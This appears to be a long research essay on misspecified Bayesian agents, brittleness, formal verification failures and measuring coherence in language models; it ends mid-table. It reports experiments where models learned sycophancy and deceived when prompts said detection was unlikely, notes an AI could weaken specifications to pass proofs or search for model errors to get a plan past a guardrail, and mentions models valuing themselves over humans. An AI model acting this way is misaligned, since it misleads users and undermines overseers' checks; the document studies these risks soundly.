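A misspecified agent can do much worse than the best hypothesis in its class before it reaches the hypothesis nearest the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this with linear regression.

In the main experiment, the quantity to predict depended on four inputs, plus random noise. The agent could choose among models with 0 to 50 inputs, one of which was the correct formula. Its only mistake was to assume that every data point was equally noisy. In fact, half of the points, chosen at random, had no noise and sat exactly at zero. The correct formula fit these easy points perfectly.

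Standard Bayesian updating favored models with far too many inputs. Over the first 100 observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the best model, and it overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but recovery took much longer when the agent could choose among models with up to 100 inputs. When the noise assumption was correct, the extra models did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the agent would never recover if there were no limit on the number of inputs. Their experiments suggest this but don't prove it. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial problem.

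Bayesian updating scores hypotheses by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the data, and by this score the agent forecast better than any single model in its class. A blend of many wrong models can achieve this, so the posterior didn't settle on the best one. But the agent's task was to predict with a small squared error, and the blend did this poorly.

Their remedy is to learn more slowly by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

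new posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent learns nothing. Their method, SafeBayes, tries a range of learning rates and measures how well the resulting posteriors would have predicted each observation from the ones before it. It scores the individual models instead of their blend, so bad models can't score well just because their blend predicts well. In a simpler version of the experiment, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4.

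SafeBayes did far better than standard updating when the noise assumption was wrong, and only slightly worse in the main experiment when the assumption was right. With the wrong assumption, it needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy as with the right one, which is reasonable because half of the points carried little information. Choosing η by a standard Bayesian method failed badly.

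The proof that SafeBayes finds the best hypothesis assumes that no observation favors one hypothesis over another by more than a fixed factor. It also requires a prior that gives enough probability to hypotheses near the best one, and it applies only to an average of the successive posteriors. Even when these conditions hold, the agent gets only the best hypothesis in its class. A learning rate of 1/100 would correct the factory agent's overconfidence about the failure rate, because the agent would count 100 simultaneous failures as one. But after 1,000 days, it would still give total failure a probability of around 10^−130.

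### Small errors and large changes

If every model is slightly wrong, it matters how much a slight error can change the posterior. In simple problems, the change is small. Owhadi and colleagues consider a bag with 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn from the bag lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair coin is about 91%. If the supposedly fair coins actually land tails 51% of the time, the correct probability is about 92%.

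When measurements are very precise, a tiny error in an agent's model can determine what it concludes. Suppose a gauge shows a pressure between 5 and 6 bar to seven decimal places, so that there are ten million possible readings. The agent's models of safe and dangerous plants both make every reading equally likely. The gauge shows 5.2817364. Suppose the model of safe plants is then changed to make this one reading a billion times less likely, with the missing probability spread over the others. No event's probability in that model changes by more than one in ten million, but the agent becomes practically certain that the plant is dangerous. The same change to its model of dangerous plants instead would make it practically certain that the plant is safe.

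Owhadi and colleagues call this brittleness, and they proved that it can happen for almost any standard model with continuous measurements, however small the allowed changes to the model. If the measurements are precise enough, some allowed change will move the posterior estimate to the top of the range possible under the original model, and another will move it to the bottom, no matter how much data there is.

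They argue that brittleness is the price of being able to learn. In one example, the highest possible prior estimate of some quantity is 0.5, and the agent knows the probability of each observation only to within a factor of γ. After n very precise observations, the posterior estimate can be as high as

1 ÷ (1 + γ^(−2n))

If γ is 1, the estimate can't move from 0.5, so the agent is stable but learns nothing. If γ is 1.1, the limit is 0.87 after ten observations and 0.9999 after 50. Small errors in the likelihoods multiply across observations, just as the evidence does.

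The main objection is that the worst cases depend on the data. *Brittleness and Bayesian Inference*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that a prior has to come before the data, so priors built around a particular observation aren't valid. Nobody could have put the gap at 5.2817364 without already knowing the reading. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the standard way to test a Bayesian conclusion is to look for the worst prior in some class, and that prior always depends on the data.

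In *Wasserman on Wasserman*, Wasserman (2013) considered the challenge unanswered. Later work has clarified when it applies. Evans notes in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews* that the result depends on which priors the analyst allows and how they measure robustness. Similarly, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) write in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that the posterior is robust if only finitely many features of the prior are in doubt, but brittle if the analyst fixes finitely many features and leaves the rest open.

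*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) proved that small enough changes to the prior or the log-likelihood lead to small changes in the posterior. This is consistent with brittleness because the two results measure changes differently. The gap in the gauge example covers a tiny share of all possible readings, but it changes the log-likelihood of the actual reading enormously.

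For one common measure of distance, Sprungk's bound allows the posterior to move at most 2/Z times as far as the prior did, where Z is the average likelihood of the data under the prior. The valve agent's clean report has a Z of 0.76, so the limit is about 2.6 times. If Z is one in a million, the limit is two million times, which is too large to offer any protection. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, proved that the posterior itself generally becomes more sensitive as it becomes more concentrated, so the problem isn't just a weakness of the bound.

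Engineers can reduce the problem by using less precise data, as *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) suggests. If the agent rounds the pressure to the nearest 0.1 bar, the same gap changes its odds by only about one part in a million. A gap in exactly the wrong place is also unlikely to arise by chance. But a neural network that estimates likelihoods may have many small errors, and an AI system trying to get a plan past a guardrail could search for them.

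### When actions shape the data

In the cases so far, the agent's mistakes haven't affected what it observes. When they do, the hypothesis nearest the truth depends on how the agent behaves, which in turn depends on which hypothesis it believes.

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo describe where this process can end. In the equilibrium they define, the agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs include only the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured on the data the strategy produces. They proved that if a Bayesian learner's behavior settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

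In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, gives praise or criticism, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor doesn't know about regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The instructor assumes that the second performance will equal the first, plus some effect of the feedback and some noise. Students who hear criticism have mostly done badly, so they tend to improve, while students who hear praise have mostly done well and tend to get worse. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm.

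This belief leads to more criticism. Suppose the instructor's loss from undeserved criticism is twice the amount by which the student's performance exceeded the average. In equilibrium, the instructor then criticizes about 81% of students, including many who did better than average. The instructor believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by 1.43, although neither has any effect on it.

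The dogmatic agent from the last section never tried the actions that would have corrected it. The instructor keeps trying both kinds of feedback and still never learns the truth, because no hypothesis in the class allows for regression to the mean. Adding one term to the model so that the first performance counts for less would fix the problem.

Some agents can't settle on one action. In another example, a seller can charge a price of 2 or 10, but none of the seller's hypotheses fits the demand at both prices. Charging either price for long enough makes the other look better. In equilibrium, the seller charges the lower price only 35 times out of 36, even though that price always brings in more revenue. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to agents whose actions never settle. Their posteriors stay near whichever hypotheses best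 fit their mix of actions so far.

### Epistemic traps

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain why AI systems flatter their users. Its agent wants approval and can either agree with a user's mistaken belief or correct it honestly. In the agent's model, which has a single parameter θ, users approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so the agent can't represent a world in which users usually approve of both.

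If the agent agrees a share s of the time, the nearest value of θ is

s × (true approval rate for agreement) + (1 − s) × (1 − true approval rate for honesty)

and the agent prefers to agree when this is above 0.5. Suppose users approve of 80% of honest answers and 70% of sycophantic ones. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.7. It infers that users would approve of honesty only 30% of the time, so it continues to agree. An agent that is always honest learns that θ is 0.2 and stays honest. The dividing line is at 60%: an agent that has agreed more often than that moves toward agreeing always.

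| Approval of honest answers | Approval of sycophantic answers | An agent that knows both rates | The agent with one parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | Honest | Honest |
| 80% | 70% | Honest | Either, depending on its past behavior |
| 40% | 30% | Honest | Switches back and forth |
| 30% | 70% | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |

To rule out sycophancy for this agent, users must therefore approve of honest answers more than half the time and of sycophantic ones less than half the time. Otherwise, the agent could still be sycophantic even when honesty is more rewarding than flattery.

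The 50% threshold comes from the assumption that the two approval rates sum to 1. If the agent believed that they summed to 1.4, the threshold would be 70%. In the model, a misspecified agent can learn to flatter even when honesty would win approval more often, but this is no reason to expect a 50% threshold in real systems.

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models from 2024 and 2025: two versions of Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They tried 100 combinations of approval rates. For each combination, a model spent 50 rounds answering questions that contained factual errors, with the results of the last ten rounds included in its prompt. They repeated each run ten times with different random outcomes.

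The results matched the predicted pattern. When honesty had a high approval rate and sycophancy a low one, the typical rate of sycophantic answers was close to zero in all six models. When the approval rates were reversed, the models were sycophantic nearly all the time. When both approval rates were high, the results varied widely from run to run, and when both were low, the models switched most often.

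A second experiment concerned deception. Honesty earned 10 points, successful deception earned 100, and getting caught lost 100, so deception had a higher expected score than honesty only if the chance of getting caught was below 45%. Xu and colleagues used system prompts to give the models different beliefs about this chance, and varied the true chance from 0 to 100%.

| Range of beliefs in the prompt | How often the models deceived |
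|---|---|
| 0–10% | Nearly always, even when they almost always got caught |
| 10–60% | Sometimes, and less often as the true chance rose |
| 90–100% | Almost never, even when they could not get caught |

These experiments probably don't test a theory of Bayesian learners. Xu and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a language model learning from examples in its prompt behaves as if it were updating by Bayes' rule. Even if that is approximately right, an agent doesn't need a misspecified model to produce the sycophancy results. An agent could represent any pair of approval rates for agreement and honesty, start with an estimate of 50% for each, remember only the last ten rounds and pick whichever option looks better. After ten rounds of agreeing, it has no evidence about honesty and falls back on 50%. It therefore tends to keep agreeing if users approve of agreement more than half the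 time, and to try honesty if they don't. This gives the same dividing lines, with the agent locking in to one behavior when both rates are high and switching between them when both are low.

The experiments count against the idea that the models already know the true rates and respond optimally. They don't show whether the cause is misspecification, a short memory or a simple habit of repeating whatever just worked. In the deception experiment, the models may also have been following the prompt without holding the belief it described. Even that would show that a claim in a system prompt can outweigh a long series of failures. But the models' weights didn't change in either experiment, so neither tests how sycophancy or deception develops during training.

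### What the remedies still assume

The factory shows how differently the possible remedies work.

| What the agent does | Its probability of total failure after 1,000 days | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes independent failures | Below 10^−190 | Failures really are independent |
| Also uses a learning rate of 1/100 | About 10^−130 | The best hypothesis in the class is good enough |
| Adds a hypothesis of a shared fault | About 0.01 | Somebody thought of shared faults |
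| Considers every possible pattern of failures at a rate of 1% per machine | Up to 0.01 | The rate is right and caution is affordable |

The last row is an example of imprecise probability, in which an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one. The set includes every way the machines' failures might be connected. The 100 machines can't all fail together more often than any one of them fails, so the highest probability of total failure in the set is 0.01. An agent that plans for the worst case buys the backup, even if nobody has told it about power cuts.

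Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research program on AI alignment, builds a theory of learning on sets of probability distributions. Its proponents argue that realizability is impossible for an agent in the real world because the world contains the agent and is more complex than the agent, which therefore can't hold a complete and exact hypothesis about the world. A set of distributions can describe some parts of the world and leave the rest open.

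In their main example, an opponent called Omega can ask either of two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A player who bets on the answer wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. A Bayesian named Bob expects to make 5 cents on average, so he bets. But Omega is good at predicting both the answers and Bob's bets, and it asks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose the question. In the worst case, she would lose money on average, so she declines to bet.

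A commenter on the introduction doubts that an agent needs to simulate the world exactly to learn about it, because a single well-chosen test can sometimes distinguish between two hypotheses that are both too complex to compute in general. The reply is that such cases are rare, and that any class of hypotheses that people could write down and an agent could feasibly learn from is unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. This is a good argument that the agent's hypotheses will be incomplete, but how much harm this does depends on what they leave out.

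Infra-Bayesian agents still need a set that contains the truth. This is easier to achieve than a single correct hypothesis, but somebody has to decide what to leave open. A set that allowed any failure rate but still assumed independence would not protect the factory agent. A set that leaves too much open, like the tank model with the wider range, may never permit a useful action. The brittleness theorems show how easily this happens. If analysts specify only finitely many features of a continuous system, the range of possible conclusions can still be as wide as possible after they see the data.

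Xu and colleagues propose designing an agent's beliefs so that unsafe actions never look worthwhile to it. In their experiment, the models that expected to get caught at least 90% of the time behaved well, although this belief was often false. They define a system as safe if every behavior that could persist as it learns is safe. Which behaviors could persist depends on the agent's hypotheses, its objective and the true process that generates its feedback. A designer who doesn't know that process would have to show that the agent behaves safely under every process that might be the true one.

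## Where formally verified software has failed

Programmers have been proving software correct for decades, and other researchers have then searched the verified software for bugs. Their findings are practical evidence about where failures still come from when the reasoning is sound, which theory alone can't settle.

### What a proof connects

A proof about software connects a program P, a specification S of what the program should do, and assumptions A about everything the program depends on, such as the network, the operating system and the processor. The theorem usually has this form:

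if the environment satisfies A, then every run of P satisfies S

Suppose a controller must keep a valve shut whenever a gauge reads above 8 bar, and someone proves that its code does this for every possible reading. The tank can still burst even though the theorem is true. The gauge might stick, which violates the proof's assumption that the readings are accurate. The tank's real limit might be 7 bar, which makes the requirement wrong. Or a bug in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, might cause the machine to run something other than the verified code.

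The theorem is in doubt only if its proof contains an error. To prevent such errors, researchers write proofs in systems such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean, where a small program checks every step. The trusted computing base is everything that people must trust without proof, which normally includes this checker, the specification, the hardware and often the compiler.

### A verified compiler

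CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language, developed mainly by the computer scientist Xavier Leroy. Its central theorem is that the translated program behaves as the original did. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

Csmith is a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. Its developers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

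Researchers found six mistranslations in the verified C compiler CompCert. All were in the front end, which first processes the source code and wasn't covered by the proof. One program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that was either 0 or 1. This is always true, but the translated program evaluated it as false because the front end had mishandled the signed comparison.

Two more bugs came from the proof's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers down to −32,768, but CompCert generated that instruction with −44,432 in the field. The model left out the limit, so the theorem held for a PowerPC with a wider field than the real one has. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would, so no faulty program resulted.

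The verified parts of CompCert did very well. Csmith mainly targets a compiler's middle end, which rearranges programs to make them faster, and it found middle-end bugs in every compiler it tested except CompCert. Leroy extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, even after about six years of processor time spent testing it.

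### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when some of them crash or messages go missing. The protocols for this are hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs, reading the code and specifications and running tests in which packets arrived twice or disk operations failed.

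| System | Code linking the verified part to its surroundings | Specification | Verification tools | Verified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a type of message that can get lost or arrive twice, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. The theorems remained true, but they relied on assumptions that the surrounding code did not meet.

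One of Verdi's eight bugs appeared in code that came directly from the verified program. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory and crashed. The function was logically correct, but the proof didn't cover its memory use.

IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to carry out each request exactly once. If the network duplicated a request to transfer money, a server could meet the specification and still transfer the money twice. IronFleet's code did filter out duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. A sample program in Chapar was supposed to check that a photo was available whenever the post announcing it was available. It checked for the post instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

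The bugs in IronFleet's tools were more serious for the proof itself, because they could lead a developer to believe a theorem that nobody had proved. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, the build tool could report that verification had succeeded, even for code containing a plainly false assertion. IronFleet's distribution included incompatible files that caused this crash. None of the critical bugs was in the core of the verifier, which does the logical reasoning.

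Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. For comparison, they examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, since the unverified systems had many more features and users.

### The assumptions behind seL4

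seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls other programs' access to memory and the processor. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code meets a detailed specification. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and some hand-written machine-level code were correct. Researchers later removed the compiler from this list by proving that the compiled kernel matches the C code.

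A further proof, finished in 2012, shows that seL4 can prevent programs in separate partitions from passing information to one another through stored data. The proof doesn't cover information passed through timing, and it assumes that the kernel's mechanism for delivering interrupts, which are signals from hardware devices, is switched off.

Murray and the other researchers who wrote the secrecy proof had warned that a processor might contain extra storage that the kernel never reads and therefore fails to clear. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, reports that Anna Lyons found such a case within a month, on the type of processor for which the researchers had verified seL4. The processor records whether a program has reserved a piece of memory, and the kernel didn't reset that record when switching between programs. One program could in principle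 use it to signal to another.

The theorem was still true because its hardware model didn't include the record. The researchers then used a more complete model of the processor, which others had tested against real chips, and a new proof to check whether they had missed anything similar.

Hardware can also break assumptions that seem too obvious to write down. Most proofs about software assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In a "row-hammer" attack, a program accesses some cells so often that the values in neighboring cells change.

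### Attacks outside the theorem

WPA2 is the security standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks for more than a decade. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how an attacker within radio range could decrypt traffic anyway:

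1. The device receives the third message, installs the key, sets its packet counter to its starting value and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter.
4. The device now encrypts new packets with key and counter combinations that it has already used.

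WPA2 uses the key and the counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, K, and combines it with the data. Write ⊕ for the operation that gives 0 when two bits match and 1 when they differ. If two packets, P1 and P2, use the same K, anyone who records both can combine them:

(P1 ⊕ K) ⊕ (P2 ⊕ K) = P1 ⊕ P2

K cancels out, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can read the other. The attacker never learns the key, so both properties that He and colleagues proved still hold. Their model of the handshake didn't include when a device should install the key. The flaw was in the standard itself, so even correct implementations were vulnerable. Software updates fixed it by preventing devices from reinstalling a key already in use.

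MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2013) gives an older example. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system is as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker who could trick a user into decrypting a chosen message could break the whole system.

A small example with n = 77 shows how the attack works. Rabin's system encrypts a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and asks the user to decrypt the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 encrypt to 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the user replies with 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. The attacker now has the secret factors, 7 and 11, and can decrypt everything. (A reply of 32 also works, but 10 and 67 reveal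 nothing, so the attacker may need a few tries.) The attack is consistent with Rabin's theorem, since both rely on the fact that anyone able to decrypt messages can also factor n.

Sometimes the proof is wrong. In 2007, cryptographers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later others showed that the scheme was easy to break. People had checked the proof by hand and missed an error. A machine check would be much more likely to catch such a mistake.

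### Why the verified parts held up

A single programming mistake can make ordinary software fail, but verified software can violate a proved property only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first. Fonseca and colleagues think this explains why they found no protocol bugs. The code around the verified part can still fail because of a single mistake.

This suggests extending proofs to more of the system, and Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, has long argued for verifying systems from end to end. Bugs often appear where two layers meet because their developers made slightly different assumptions. An end-to-end proof requires both layers to use the same description of the boundary. Developers must prove that the lower layer behaves as described, and the proof of the upper layer can rely only on that description. One of these proofs will fail if the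 description includes more than the lower layer provides or less than the upper layer needs.

In 2021, Chlipala's group verified a small device that switches a light on and off in response to network messages. A single theorem covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor design. People no longer have to trust the specification of the processor's instructions, because the proof uses it only as an intermediate step.

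An end-to-end proof of this kind would probably have exposed CompCert's missing 16-bit limit and Verdi's unsafe snapshots. It would not have exposed the omission in the WPA2 proof or the gap in IronFleet's specification, because no further layer relied on those descriptions. It would also still assume that the physical hardware underneath the lowest layer behaves as specified.

*How can you trust formally verified software?* (Reid, 2017) offers related advice from the chip designer Arm. The specification of Arm's processors runs to thousands of pages, and a proof about software that relies on it inherits its errors. Reid recommends testing such specifications and using each one for several purposes. For example, engineers who use the same specification to verify new processors are likely to find errors that would also have undermined proofs about software.

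### What a proof delivers

Murray and van Oorschot, like both sides of the debate over guaranteed safe AI, accept that a proof about a model can't by itself show that a real system is secure. But security reviewers can use a proof to decide where to look. Klein said the seL4 proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation," so reviewers can concentrate on the assumptions.

Testing often relies on worse assumptions than formal verification does. Passing a long series of random tests shows that a program is safe only if it never enters a state the tests missed, and any substantial program almost certainly will. Writing a proof can also reveal bugs by forcing people to understand a system in detail, so even an unfinished proof may be useful.

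Besides requiring labor, a proof may lead developers to add restrictions that don't stop any real attack, just so the proof goes through. Most systems need interrupts, but seL4's secrecy theorem applies only with interrupt delivery disabled. A version of the theorem that covers memory but ignores leaks through interrupts may well be true, but nobody had proved it at the time of the paper. Murray and van Oorschot ask how much value a proof keeps when one of its many assumptions fails. They expect it keeps some but know of no way to measure how much.

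Even experts find it hard to work out what a theorem covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. Many people take "proved secure" to mean secure against every attack.

Muehlhauser applied the same reasoning to advanced AI, arguing that nobody could be certain that a formal specification of "friendliness" captured everything people care about, or that a complex proof had no errors. He thought friendliness would be much harder to specify than security because it involves difficult philosophical questions. In his view, proofs could increase confidence in an AI system but never guarantee how it would behave.

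He also wrote that an AI system without a proof definitely wouldn't work. Ordinary software doesn't support such a strong claim, since most of the programs people rely on have no proofs. His argument depends on the stakes being higher than for ordinary software and on the system being able to modify itself.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In the project described in that paper, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

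The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Many open-source libraries already had such tests through OSS-Fuzz, a service run by Google. Software converted the tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input would make them fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope of the results. For each of 239 test programs, the theorem is roughly:

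for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, when it runs in the modeled RISC-V and Linux environment

Testing could never cover so many possible inputs, as with the messages that reach a power grid's firewall. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. They included a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote fixes for the bugs.

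The theorems cover each library only as far as its test programs use it, and those programs run a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem applies only to the repaired version. The proofs also concern code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few personal computers use. Compiling the same library for another processor produces a different program, and that compiler might introduce its own errors.

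Researchers have begun to address the last of these problems. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program compiled for x86, the type of processor in most personal computers and servers. The proof is about the machine instructions, so it holds even if the compiler that produced them has bugs.

A more basic limit is that a program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input could satisfy the no-crash theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about errors like this, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These errors rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect.

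### Cheap proofs and scarce specifications

OpenNET counts about 180 million lines of proofs. Nobody is going to read them all, and nobody has to. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction*, before the project, that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again.

A proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving. Suppose a developer asks for a verified sorting program and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. To rule this out, the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. An AI system under pressure to produce a valid proof may find it easier to weaken the specification than to fix the program.

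*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an engineer at Anthropic asked an AI model to formalize one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but note that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications, modeling the environment and choosing assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the older cases support it.

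The no-crash project avoided most of this work by using a property that almost every program should have. Other properties have to be written for each program. A published standard can help, though most software doesn't have one. The same project used Claude to prove that compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib data format.

Reviewers can test a specification by breaking the program and checking whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by making random changes to the code. In three parts of IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that turned off the duplicate filter and still passed verification. This method can reveal that a specification ignores something the program already does, but not that both leave out a requirement.

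The assumptions behind a proof also need review. The Ethereum Foundation audited the verification of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The verification relied on standard assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's proof checker, and on assumptions particular to the project, including the consistency of memory and the correctness of certain lookup tables. Lean also lets developers declare axioms, which the checker accepts without proof, so an auditor has to find every axiom. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but complains that people now use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

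### How far the comparison reaches

A proof that an AI agent reasons coherently is like the verified core of one of these systems. The agent's hypotheses, prior, observation model and objective are like the specification and the assumptions about the environment. The software record suggests that such a proof could eliminate a whole class of errors, and that most remaining failures would come from those inputs. The evidence for this pattern is limited, however, because Fonseca and colleagues studied three prototypes and concentrated on their source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere.

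The comparison with verified software probably makes the problem look easier than it is for AI. The faulty parts of the distributed systems were typically a few hundred lines of code, which an engineer can read in a day, while the assumptions of a trained AI model are spread over billions of numbers that nobody wrote. Software developers also had clear evidence of failures, such as a crashed server or a wrong output, and could usually fix them, whereas harm from bad advice may never be traced to the AI system that gave it.

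The greatest difference is what the specifications cover. Suppose an AI agent manages appointments at a hospital. Engineers could prove that it never double-books a doctor, never loses a request and never shows one patient's records to another. These guarantees would be worth having, but the agent could still give the earliest appointments to the patients who complain most and leave the sickest waiting. To rule that out, someone would have to define which patients should come first, and doctors disagree about that. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to write specifications for well-understood fields, but nobody has one for good behavior in general.

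Experts can disagree about what even a narrow property requires. Fonseca and colleagues reported that IronFleet could pass verification without handling duplicate requests properly, but its developers didn't consider this a bug. The two groups disagreed about whether linearizability, a property in the research literature since 1990, requires a server to carry out each request only once.

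## Whether coherence and good conduct go together in current AI models

Verified software has a core that someone has proved correct. Nobody has a comparable proof for language models, so researchers have to measure how coherent the models are. If more coherent models also behaved better, coherence might be useful evidence of safety even without a proof about behavior.

### Updating and forecasting

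Under Bayes' rule, new evidence should multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, whatever the odds were before. Researchers can therefore test whether a model updates correctly without judging whether its prior is reasonable.

In 2025, Sohaib Imran and colleagues tested how closely language models follow this rule, using models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Larger and more capable models followed it more closely. But the test measures only changes in the odds and takes the likelihoods from the model itself, so the valve agent with the 0.01 prior and the one that trusts inspectors too much would both get a perfect score.

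Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested whether language models' guesses improve with more evidence. A simulated traveler repeatedly chose among flights, and the model had to work out what the traveler cared about. A Bayesian program's guesses improved steadily over the rounds, though it had an advantage because the simulated travelers chose in the way it assumed. The language models' guesses improved much less, and less than people's did. Training models to imitate the program made them better at this task and at others they hadn't trained on. So developers can teach a model to update more like a Bayesian, and users may benefit.

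Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested AI forecasters with the idea behind Dutch books. They measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the sure profit a trader could make from its conflicting forecasts. Researchers can calculate this profit long before the outcomes are known. More consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores.

This correlation doesn't show that removing contradictions makes forecasts much better, because more capable models may be better at both logic and forecasting. The guaranteed gain in accuracy from becoming coherent can also be tiny, as it was for the agent that was 30% sure of danger and 80% sure of safety.

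### Preferences that fit a utility function

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models have coherent preferences by having them choose between pairs of outcomes, then looking for a utility function that would reproduce their choices. More capable models made choices that fit a utility function better.

This result suggests that language models may acquire something like a utility function even if, as Thornley argued, no theorem forces a capable agent to have one. The utilities here belong to a fixed list of outcomes, so a model could have contradicted itself, and weaker models did so more often. The result is therefore not an instance of Shah's point that any behavior maximizes some utility function over histories.

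The models had some preferences that few developers would want. They sometimes valued themselves above humans, despite training meant to prevent such preferences. Making a model with these preferences more coherent would make it easier to predict but would not make it safer.

Larger models may also just answer all kinds of questions more consistently, including questions about preferences. A choice between two written descriptions is quick and has no consequences for the model, so it may be a poor guide to what the same model does over hours of work.

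### A hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at longer tasks. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose four models have to state a tank's pressure limit, which is 8 bar.

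| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
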